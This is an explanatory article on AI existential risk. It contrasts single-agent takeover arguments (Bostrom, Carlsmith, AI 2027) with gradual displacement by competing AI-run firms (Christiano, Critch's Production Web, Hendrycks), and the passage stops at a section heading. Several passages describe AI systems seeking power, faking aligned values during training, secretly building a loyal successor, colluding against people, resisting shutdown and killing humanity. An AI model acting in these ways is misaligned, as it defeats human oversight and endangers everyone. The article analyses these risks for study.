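# Existential risk from AI without a takeover: displacement by competition compared with single-agent threat models

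## What is the difference between an AI takeover and displacement by competition?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or leaves people alive but permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Most writing about it describes a takeover, in which one AI system, or several acting together, seizes control over humanity against people's will. A smaller body of work describes displacement by competition, in which people lose influence and resources to AI systems and AI-run organisations that are better at getting things done, without any agent seizing control. Either could end in human extinction, but they rest on different assumptions about AI systems and economies, so someone can reject one and still worry about the other.

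Kasirzadeh recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that in 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler raised the prospect of machines dominating people, and in 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing warned of it again. After 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out the first modern versions of this worry in informal writing, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned them into a systematic argument about takeover.

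### Definitions

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Standard definitions differ on whose future counts, which matters for displacement. Bostrom's 2013 definition concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", while the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 definition concerns humanity. A planet of thriving machines with no people would therefore be a catastrophe under Ord's definition but perhaps not under Bostrom's. Ord also reserved the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, which would exclude a slow decline by definition. Because that is a choice about words, this comparison also includes a fifty-year decline that nobody can reverse. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, remarks that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, but the rough definition is enough to compare two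 routes to the same end.

An AI system is aligned with its principal, the person or body it acts for, when it tries to do what that principal intends. A trading system can therefore be perfectly aligned with the bank that runs it and still be harmful to everyone else. A system can also fail without being misaligned. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a system whose designers want it to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, it pursued the right objective incompetently. It is misaligned with its designers only if the problem lies in what it was trying to do.

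Power-seeking means pursuing control or resources in order to achieve other goals. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs the electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the system has not tried to gain control. If it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers came to replace it, it would be seeking power.

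Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. How large the lead must be depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

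### The takeover argument

The case for expecting a takeover is a chain of four claims.

1. People build AI systems that are highly capable and goal-directed, meaning that they make plans and carry them out.
2. The goals of some of these systems differ from what people want.
3. Control and resources are useful for almost any goal, so the systems pursue them.
4. The systems gain enough of an edge over people to seize control.

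The main reason to expect goal-directed systems is that they are useful. Carlsmith observes that selling products, running experiments and winning wars all take planning, so a system that plans can do work that other systems cannot. He is wary of pushing this argument too far, because predictions of the form "people do this by planning, so machines will have to" have a poor record.

To argue that an AI's goals would differ from human goals, proponents start from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The thesis shows only that a highly intelligent machine with a terrible goal is possible. To argue that such a machine is likely, proponents add that nobody knows how to give a powerful system a particular goal. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) includes this point in its outline of the argument, which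 it then criticizes.

Bostrom calls the claim about control and resources instrumental convergence. He illustrates it with a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. People might switch it off, and their bodies contain material for more paperclips, so it has reason to get rid of them even without malice. In a small experimental parallel, OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but gave neither team any reward for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to block the entrances, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith, who cites the experiment, notes that the environment was very simple and that the researchers seem to have been looking for tool use, so the experiment illustrates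 the mechanism more than it tests it.

Carlsmith argues that people's interest in power depends on how much effort it takes to get, in answer to the common objection that plenty of clever people show little interest in it. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though they will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. An AI system that could gain control easily would be like the person crossing the street. It might still decline if its training had steered it away from such plans, and Carlsmith counts this among the ways the argument could fail.

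Versions of the argument differ most over the advantage that AI systems gain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. The threat he describes is a single agent. An early system sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements in which AI builds better AI. The first superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human intellect in virtually every field, may then hold a decisive strategic advantage. It could use that advantage to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one effective decision-maker at the top.

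Carlsmith's report of April 2021 did without most of that. It assumes no explosion and no single winner, and it breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070:

- People can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that plan, that understand how power works, and that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer it.
- Strong incentives exist to build and deploy such systems.
- Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
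- Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability conditional on the ones before it, then multiplied these to get the probability that all the premises are true. The result was about 5 per cent. He called this estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

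Later versions make stronger claims. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A sympathetic *Book Review* notes that the claim is narrower than the book's title, since it concerns superintelligence built with anything close to current techniques and under anything like present conditions. The reviewer agrees with the claim after adding "probably" before "dies".

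*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in the same year, describes a takeover month by month. Agent-4, a system built by a fictional American company called OpenBrain, develops its own goals during training. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 wins trust by giving excellent advice, trading favours with politicians and mostly following the rules. In 2028 it reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart, and a year later the two persuade their governments to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. *AI 2027* presents this as one of many possible futures and includes a second ending in which people slow down and stay in control.

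Grace mainly disputes the claims about goals. "Goal-directed" may mean relentlessly trying to control everything, or only pushing steadily in some direction. Businesses could well prefer the milder kind of system, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. A system that learns human values from examples might also get them only slightly wrong, just as image generators learned to draw faces without leaving out the nose. Grace concedes that this comparison is incomplete, because a system aware of its situation could fake the right values until it was free to act on others.

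Grace describes a world in which the first objection is right. AI systems multiply, and some trade shares, some make films, and some work to make Walmart as profitable as possible, but none shows any wish to optimise the universe. This is good news for anyone worried about takeover, but the displacement argument starts from this same world, because a system could run a retailer better than people can without wanting to optimise the universe.

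### How many agents, and does any of them mean to seize control?

The gorilla comparison fits both takeover and displacement by competition. Farmers can clear a forest without having anything against the gorillas in it. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* gives the general argument that people dominate other animals because of their cognitive abilities, so they will lose control to any "species" with greater ones. The reasoning is loose, since elephants are much more intelligent than moths and have not dominated them. It also leaves open whether people would lose control through a plot or through many ordinary transactions.

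Discussions of AI risk often conflate two questions: how many AI systems act, and whether any of them plans to gain control over humanity. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also treats intent and the number of agents as separate dimensions, and avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, which some AI risks lack. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

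| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Control is the aim** | The first superintelligence overpowers everyone in order to make paperclips | In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems strike a secret deal against people |
| **Control is nobody's aim** | One system runs a whole economy towards a flawed target, and people can no longer do without it | AI-run companies outperform and outbid people until little remains for them |

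People tend to overlook the top right cell. Carlsmith argues that the distinction between takeover and displacement doesn't match the one between a unipolar world, which has one dominant actor, and a multipolar world, which has several comparable ones. He draws another comparison from zoology, noting that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world.

On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that the first AI system able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer arrives around 2036, and that training it takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained it could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies would equal roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and their number could grow as they earned money for more hardware. None of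 them would need to be cleverer than a capable professional. Some object that many companies and governments will have AI and so will hold each other in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't help people if the systems prefer to coordinate against them. The reply is sound if the systems do prefer this, but the post assumes that they would and leaves the reasons to later work.

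AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells such a story with three leading American companies instead of one. Two misaligned systems, one American and one Chinese, join forces and gain influence over weapons in several countries, but judge that an outright takeover would probably fail. They instead bargain with a third system, aligned with its American developers. The misaligned systems get three-quarters of outer space, and humanity keeps Earth and the rest. Competition among the systems changed the terms of the deal and arguably saved people's lives, but the threat of a takeover was present throughout.

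The scenario in the bottom left cell has few advocates. Carlsmith's grid controller is a small-scale example, and he doesn't consider a failure on that scale a threat to the entire future. The version in the table scales the example up from a grid to an economy. The bottom right cell is displacement by competition. Its best-known illustration is the Production Web, a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about automated companies that increasingly trade with one another.

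Some cases fall between takeover and displacement. Carlsmith allows that many uncoordinated AI systems could each seek a little power in ways their designers never intended, and that the combined effect could be catastrophic. No system takes over humanity in that case, but each takes some power against its principal's wishes, which the companies in the displacement story do not need to do.

Speed does not distinguish a takeover from displacement, because a takeover can also be gradual. In Grace's outline of the takeover argument, AI may gain control either rapidly or by slowly accumulating resources, and most of the story in *AI 2027* is gradual. By late 2029 in that story, people know they are obsolete, and most are pretending to work or living on a luxurious basic income while robot factories spread. Without the biological weapons and the secret campaign that led up to them, the story would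 look much like displacement.

Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk also concerns how a catastrophe unfolds. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the erosion of trust, weaken a society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. Displacement is also gradual, but it does not require a breakdown. It could happen over decades of rising output, with every system working as its owner intends.

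### Misuse and power concentration

Deliberate misuse and power concentration also involve powerful AI but fit neither model. In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, for example by building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. In power concentration, a small group uses AI to gain control over everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a case of both, in which a group controls AI at least as able as the most competent people in every cognitive field, gains a decisive strategic advantage from it, and uses it to dominate the world. The AI is aligned with the group. The group takes control by force or threat, as in a takeover, but it takes control from other people and holds it itself, rather than losing it to the AI.

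Displacement could resemble power concentration for a while, since its first effect may be to make the owners of AI extremely rich. The two differ later in whether those owners keep control of what they own.

### Displacement as a chain of claims

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list displacement separately from misaligned takeover and accumulative collapse, and argue that the three rest on different enough assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. They call displacement "gradual aligned AGI takeover", although nobody takes over in it. Jan Kulveit and co-authors, whose work they cite, call it gradual disempowerment. Displacement can happen even when AI systems are aligned. Each system may do just what its own principal intends, and people may still hand over more and more control because those who hold back fall behind.

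Without the details, the argument comes to six claims, each open to a different test.

1. AI systems come to do nearly all valuable work better or more cheaply than people. This is a forecast about capability and cost, and present-day observations bear on it directly.
2. Organisations that hand work and decisions to AI beat those that keep people in the loop. The doubtful part is whether competition rewards leaving people out altogether, or only rewards using AI well.
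3. People lose bargaining power, because employers, armies and tax offices no longer depend on them. Ownership of the machines might make up for lost wages, and governments might go on serving citizens whose labour they do not need. Both possibilities need examining.
4. Land, energy and other resources go to uses that pay more than keeping people alive. That is a question for economics, about prices and about what people would still have to spend.
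5. Nobody halts or reverses the process. Here it matters whether AI systems aligned with their principals would warn people and help them coordinate, and what laws could do if they did not.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe. If people dwindle peacefully and machines flourish in their place, not everyone will agree that it is.

Like Carlsmith's premises, these claims are conditional on one another. If each of the six has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent.

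## How could humanity die out with no single agent responsible?

Scott Alexander, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch have each written stories about people losing control of a world that AI systems increasingly run. Stories have an advantage over lists of claims because the writer has to decide who does what, and in which order. The AI systems in these stories serve people to very different degrees, and some of them eventually seize control, so only parts of the stories count as displacement.

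### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone connected with it wants something besides profit.

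The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software that runs businesses. Each replacement raises profits. Later an investment fund run by an algorithm owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Alexander imagines the whole economy automated in this way. Fully automated banks lend to fully automated companies, which build mines, roads and factories for one another. The economy is growing by every usual measure, but nobody benefits. He calls this an ascended economy.

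In the smallest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, the two could keep expanding whether or not any person wanted steel or robots.

Alexander himself raises the main objection, which is that every company should ultimately serve some human demand. The first companies had only people to sell to, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on. Ownership of shares should also trace back to human investors. A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop of companies but has no reason to, so the loop would have to arise by accident. A hundred layers of companies might separate a mine from any consumer, and if each layer drifts slightly from the purposes of the one below, the mine may end up serving nobody. His real examples are two pricing algorithms that pushed a book on fly genetics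 above $20 million, and a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays between the markets. Both are odd uses of an economy, but they are far from an economy that runs without people.

An economist's reply, Consulting by RPM's *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), points out that steel comes from iron ore, and that Alexander tacitly assumes either that nobody owns the mines or that one of the two companies does. If people own the ore, the robots cannot multiply without the owners' consent. This refutes the two-company loop as Alexander describes it, but it is a weaker objection to the battery company example, because an automated fund could buy the mine from owners who were happy with the price.

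Alexander worries more about control than about loops. He imagines a ride-sharing program that pays for its own computing out of the fares. A government could arrest the programmer, but could stop the service only by arresting every driver and passenger. As such companies became more intelligent, they would find loopholes in any rule that limited their profits. One might even sacrifice its human shareholders if automated investors could replace them. By then the company would be a superintelligent system with dangerous goals, which is the scenario in the takeover argument.

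Alexander did not expect this, because he thought superintelligence would emerge suddenly in a laboratory, before anyone could build an economy around it. He considered an ascended economy likely only if the economy grew fast and AI reached human level without an intelligence explosion soon afterwards.

### What failure looks like

Alexander found little besides accident that could turn an economy away from human purposes. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) proposes two causes that are more systematic. Both depend on people having failed to align AI systems with their principals.

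The first cause is that machine learning makes it far easier to reach goals that people can measure, so progress on those goals outpaces progress on the rest. For example, an AI system can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly score the result. Similarly, a drop in reported crimes is easier to measure than a drop in actual crimes, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources.

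In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", machines that pursue measurable targets make people richer for a while. Then the measures stop reflecting what they were meant to track. Companies find that the surest way to raise profits is to manipulate customers and capture regulators. Police forces improve the public's sense of security by suppressing complaints. Investors still own their shares, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world when it is not. People notice some of these failures and correct the measures, until the system becomes too complex for humans to understand and they hand the corrections to machines that also pursue measurable targets. Countries that try to slow this process fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

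In the comments on Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann objected that organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that societies usually limit the damage. Christiano answered that machine learning consists largely of trying many things and doing more of what works, which favours measurable goals. He agreed that this was a feature of current methods that other kinds of AI might lack. Rohin Shah, another commenter, expected the problem to be solvable because the same AI systems could improve human reasoning. The whimper scenario therefore depends on AI improving people's ability to hit targets more than their ability to choose them. It also does not end in extinction. People spread to other stars, but their values become one minor influence among many.

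The second cause is selection for influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own purposes would also score well, because scoring well gets it deployed. Christiano compares such systems to corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies, which spread unless something suppresses them. Screening is difficult because a test that rewards harmless-looking systems also rewards skill at looking harmless. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. It is more likely to do so because many different goals could lead to this behaviour, but training also proceeds by small changes, so it might reach roughly the right behaviour before any system was clever enough to pretend.

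In Christiano's scenario, the influence-seekers at first make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seekers stop cooperating because they have more to gain from the aftermath. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He also describes a quieter version in which automated forces ignore an order from military leaders.

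In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Ngo doubted the chain of failures. He argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. The world could not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, he noted, but that does not make such a thing likely. Wei Dai replied that something similar happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords without strong means of coordinating. Dai thought that most leaders today refrain because they see nothing to gain from a coup. The disagreement depends on what the AI systems would gain, and the story is too sketchy to settle it. When Ngo later reread the post, he complained that it did not distinguish between shocks that society could recover from and those it could not, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario.

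Christiano's "bang" is a takeover by many systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, matched it stage by stage to Bostrom's story of an AI that conceals its aims until it can win. The "whimper" is closer to displacement, but Christiano later described its catastrophic versions as a kind of misaligned power-seeking too, in a remark a commenter quotes under the post. The nearest equivalent in Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is a world of partly misaligned AI systems that do not seek power. Davidson considers this scenario distinct and worth attention, but only possibly plausible.

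### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how trade between companies could end in human extinction. Its main story, the Production Web, goes as follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing firms turn it into management software, which studies a company's cash flow, working methods and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly, and can even settle some disputes.
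2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and takes over management jobs, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies that hold back start to lose ground.
3. The most automated companies negotiate faster and close more deals, so they trade increasingly with each other. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities team up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without any input from companies outside the web.
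4. One company develops software that can do engineering work, including work on the management software. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most of these companies. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose their paper trail. The courts are no help either, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers have never had it so good.
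6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then their facilities are everywhere, well defended, and essential to people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
7. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Arable land, drinking water, atmospheric oxygen and other things that people need and machines do not gradually run out, until humans can no longer survive.

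Most of the early steps extend things that businesses already do, and some people are now asking practical questions about the later ones. *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) discusses Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and read one another's posts. Clark asks what will happen when such agents have a currency for trading with each other and start offering people money to do tasks. Agents that pay each other would still be far from companies that can do without human suppliers.

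One reviewer of Critch's post doubted that a large part of the economy would promptly make whatever change is most efficient, as happens in nearly every scenario in the post. Big enough companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel against automation. The reviewer thought more detailed scenarios could probably address these objections. Corporate inefficiency and customer resistance would slow the Production Web more than they would stop it, unless people used the extra years to change the rules.

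The companies' objectives are also less benign than "do what the owners want". Critch loosely describes them as maximising production, but their true objectives are large, opaque sets of parameters left over from training in the early years of the software boom. He and Christiano later disagreed about whether such companies could count as aligned with their shareholders.

### What stays the same when the details change

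Critch tells the story in three versions, 1a, 1b and 1c. The steps above follow 1a, and the other two change who does what.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First jobs to go** | Management | Engineering | Management |
| **Money** | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep the companies' business |
| **Governments** | Cannot follow the transactions | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, then compete to relax the rules |
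| **Ending** | People run out of what they need to live | The same | The same |

In Version 1c, which portrays governments most favorably, they require the companies and their banks to explain how their spending will benefit society. Some countries then loosen these requirements to attract companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen theirs too or lose importance. When citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

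Critch calls what the versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends toward the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. He illustrates it with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives when different people lead at different times. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

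A process like this usually stays on course because of a control loop, feedback that corrects departures from the path. In the Production Web the feedback is competition. If a company keeps its human managers and becomes slower as a result, faster companies take its customers, and the automated share of the economy grows anyway. If a country insists on careful audits, investment goes elsewhere. Someone who understood the feedback could predict that machines would replace people, even without knowing whether managers or engineers would be replaced first.

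Critch applies the same idea to war. Two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one variant, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers decide, but they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. In both variants, a malfunction kills everyone. Having officers decide makes no difference, because the danger comes from the countries answering threats with threats, and the officers' orders keep them doing so.

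The three versions of the Production Web illustrate what Critch means by a robust process, but they are poor evidence that a real economy would behave like one, because he chose to end all three the same way. To show that it would, someone would have to find that companies and countries lose out to competitors if they hold back at each stage, including the last.

Suppose that one of the versions came true. Critch offers two explanations of why humanity died out:

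- **Agent-focused:** many agents destroyed humanity between them. Each played a significant part, and none was primarily responsible.
- **Agent-agnostic:** competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded people, first from control of the world and then from existence.

He considers the two kinds of explanation compatible, in the way that chemistry and biology both describe the human body. But they suggest different remedies, since one focuses on the preferences of each system and the other on the pressure on all of them. One reader praised the post for showing that structural problems exist but called it a distraction from the biggest problems, which the reader thought concerned agency. The agent-agnostic explanation would add something to a list of culprits if, after somebody removed the company that did the most damage, a competitor soon took over its business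 and behaved the same way.

### Does the last step hide a takeover?

In every version of the Production Web, people eventually want to stop the machines and cannot. The obvious explanation is that the machines prevent them by force. If so, the story ends in a takeover, and competition only explains how the machines became able to carry it out.

Carl Shulman made this objection in 2019, two years before the Production Web appeared, in a comment on Christiano's post. He thought that Christiano's phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into picturing a future without robot armies. Shulman argued that any effective army would by then be robotic, so a conflict between AI systems and humanity would involve military force that people could not overcome, even if united. He had seen a Vox article make this mistake by taking Christiano's "whimper" scenario to mean that people would become irrelevant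 without quite dying out. He also thought the scenario was unstable. If people still had reasonably well-aligned AI, they would use it to repair the damage, and if they had lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

Christiano conceded that robot armies were an important part of the bang scenario and that he had understated the destruction. He expected a robot takeover even in the whimper scenario, perhaps about a year after things had gone wrong. He had concentrated on the earlier period because people could still have done something then. Once robots were killing everyone, it would be far too late, and he would blame the earlier loss of control. He also expected failure to come before AI systems could win a war against a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing such a war.

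In a comment on the same post, Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether there would be an army at all. She described AI systems that gain control mostly by persuasion and get rid of people as an afterthought, perhaps with everyone agreeing to a "euthanasia" without understanding what it means. Her example has no robot soldiers, but it is still a takeover because the systems manipulate people to gain control.

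The Production Web stories also involve force. The facilities in version 1a are "well-defended", and version 1c mentions civil war. Critch also wrote a fast version, 1d, in which automated organisations that bargain in a new digital currency transform the world in little more than a year. They give away houses and food, and run anonymous news sites that improve their public image. When they broker a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, lethal drones visit some heads of state to pressure them to comply. Three of the organisations later cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and divide the planet into fortified sectors. A group of machines that disarms governments by threatening their leaders has carried out a takeover, even if competitive pressures led to it.

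The slow versions have a better defence. Displacement excludes the seizure of control, but not locks, guards and police. Factories have these today, even when their owners have no wish to rule the country. In version 1c, governments hold back largely because their citizens depend on the companies, so the companies' defences might deter an attack without anyone firing a shot. By then, people have also given up most of their influence through transactions they agreed to, such as buying the software, accepting the retirement package and relaxing an audit. An army at the end of that process would be a consequence of the loss of control, so anyone who watched only for armies would notice the problem too late.

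This defence works well for step 6, where people find that they cannot shut the companies down, but much less well for step 7. People who are running out of water will try to take it from the companies, which must then let them have it or use force to stop them. Guarding a reservoir against people who need it to live is hard to distinguish from seizing control over them. The story could avoid this if companies outbid people for land and water and courts enforced the sales, but the Production Web does not include that argument about prices. Shulman's objection is therefore right about the ending of the story as Critch tells it, even though competition may have caused most of what led up to it.

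### Why would nobody prevent the ending?

Step 7 has a further difficulty, which would remain even if the companies had no weapons. A commenter on Kulveit and co-authors' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) asked for a single story, plausible at every step, in which AI systems colonise the stars with values that no human endorses while the remaining people slowly starve. The commenter could easily imagine power ending up with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, but found it harder to see how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. The commenter concluded that the paper lacked an "existence proof", a concrete example showing that such an outcome is possible.

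Another sceptic in the debate about that paper doubted that countries would still be failing to coordinate by the time industry was literally boiling the oceans. The same doubt applies to the Production Web. A shortage of farmland or drinking water is hard to miss, and it threatens board members and heads of government along with everyone else. Oxygen depletion would be even harder to miss, because the atmosphere contains so much oxygen that industry would have to grow enormously before people had trouble breathing. Each company might still prefer that the others cut back, but governments would have a much stronger reason to intervene than when the only complaint was that nobody understood the companies' accounts.

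The best reply is that by the time people had a reason to stop the companies, they would no longer be able to. In Critch's order of events, people lose that power at step 6, and the shortages come at step 7. Before the shortages, they enjoy years of cheap goods, and any country that intervenes early gives up some of its prosperity to countries that do not. The danger lies between the two steps, when stopping the companies is already impossible but still seems unnecessary. This is not absurd, since people often put off dealing with a slow problem while it is making them richer.

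For the reply to succeed, though, the companies must become strong enough to resist governments during those good years and then stop supplying people. Critch gives some reasons for the first, namely the defences and the dependence, but very little for the second. In the story, the companies supply people because they need to appease them, but companies also supply people who pay, and they answer to their shareholders. Something must have happened to the money and the shares by the time the companies stop supplying people. This is the least supported part of the Production Web, and Critch covers it and the extinction that follows in two sentences.

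## Why would competition favour AI systems that leave people out?

The competition that drives the Production Web is an example of selection, in which variants that copy themselves, spread or gain resources faster than others make up a growing share of the total. Selection could displace people only if leaving them out is an advantage and remains one until people lose something they need.

### Selection needs no intention

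In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread better than others (differential success). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to products as well as animals. Web browsers, for example, had different features, and each new version built on older ones. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for browsers that worked better, and Microsoft's current browser is based on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

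The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between firms, between militaries and between AI systems meets the same conditions.

| | Firms | Militaries | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variation** | Some automate more decisions than others | Some give their weapons more autonomy | Systems differ in skills, goals and constraints |
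| **Retention** | Firms keep what works and imitate rivals | Armies keep their methods and copy foreign weapons | Developers reuse earlier models, data and code |
| **Differential success** | Cheaper or faster firms gain customers | Weaker armies lose wars | Developers copy some systems widely and retire others |

Hendrycks expects competition to make firms and armies hand decisions to AI even when they see the danger. Commanders who believe there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons may accept that risk if they are sure they will lose a war in which only the enemy has such weapons. Companies face a milder version of this choice, because an AI system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and so will sometimes earn more.

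Selection would also shape the AI systems. Being useful helps a system spread, but so does seeming useful or being hard to switch off. Animals often cooperate because they are related or can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would protect people, because they are not related to AI systems and would have little to offer machines that do everything better.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, however. Hendrycks applies them to car designs and musical genres, which have not displaced anyone. Whether AI displaces people depends on how strong the selection is and which traits it favours. Selection among militaries may be weak because wars between major powers are rare. Armies adopt new weapons mostly because commanders expect to lose without them, and commanders can also foresee other dangers.

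Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" very broadly, for any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. A program that replaces a clerk would count, even if it did not understand that it was replacing anyone. Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that his conclusion about dominance-seeking AI systems depends on a narrower idea, the blind selection that shaped wild animals. This objection is a serious problem for an argument about takeover, but it matters less for displacement, which does not require dominance-seeking systems.

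### How quickly an advantage adds up

Suppose that two groups have resources x₁ and x₂, which grow at continuous rates r₁ and r₂. After t years, the ratio between them is

x₁(t) / x₂(t) = [x₁(0) / x₂(0)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)t)

For a given starting share, how soon AI-run firms overtake everything else depends only on the difference between the two growth rates. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of all resources and grow by 30 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. The difference in continuous rates is ln(1.30/1.03), or about 0.233. The AI-run firms reach half of the total when their ratio to everything else has risen from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes ln(99) / 0.233, or about 20 years. They would have only 9 per cent after ten years, but 92 per cent after thirty.

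The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If the AI-run firms grew by 5 per cent a year instead of 30, they would need about 240 years to reach half. Growth of 30 per cent is also hard to sustain. By the time the firms had 99 per cent of all resources, after about 40 years, they would be more than 300 times the size of the whole economy at the start. They might well run short of something before then.

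The other group's resources would have more than tripled during those 40 years, even though its share fell from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. A shrinking share would reduce people's influence, but it would threaten their survival only if the larger group took something that people needed.

The formula also treats growth rates as fixed, but AI systems may design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree in which each program proposes new ones and people decide how much computing power each gets. It proves that a group of programs with higher long-run growth than all the others eventually dominates, which extends the arithmetic of shares to lineages. A program that does well today but designs poor successors will lose out, because its descendants' success matters more than its own.

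The average program does not necessarily become more successful over time, because every program might design a worse one. Harris shows that success does rise to the highest reachable level if success has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of passing on its design in a locked form. Competition therefore produces ever fitter machines only if something also preserves good designs.

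### What happens when resources run short

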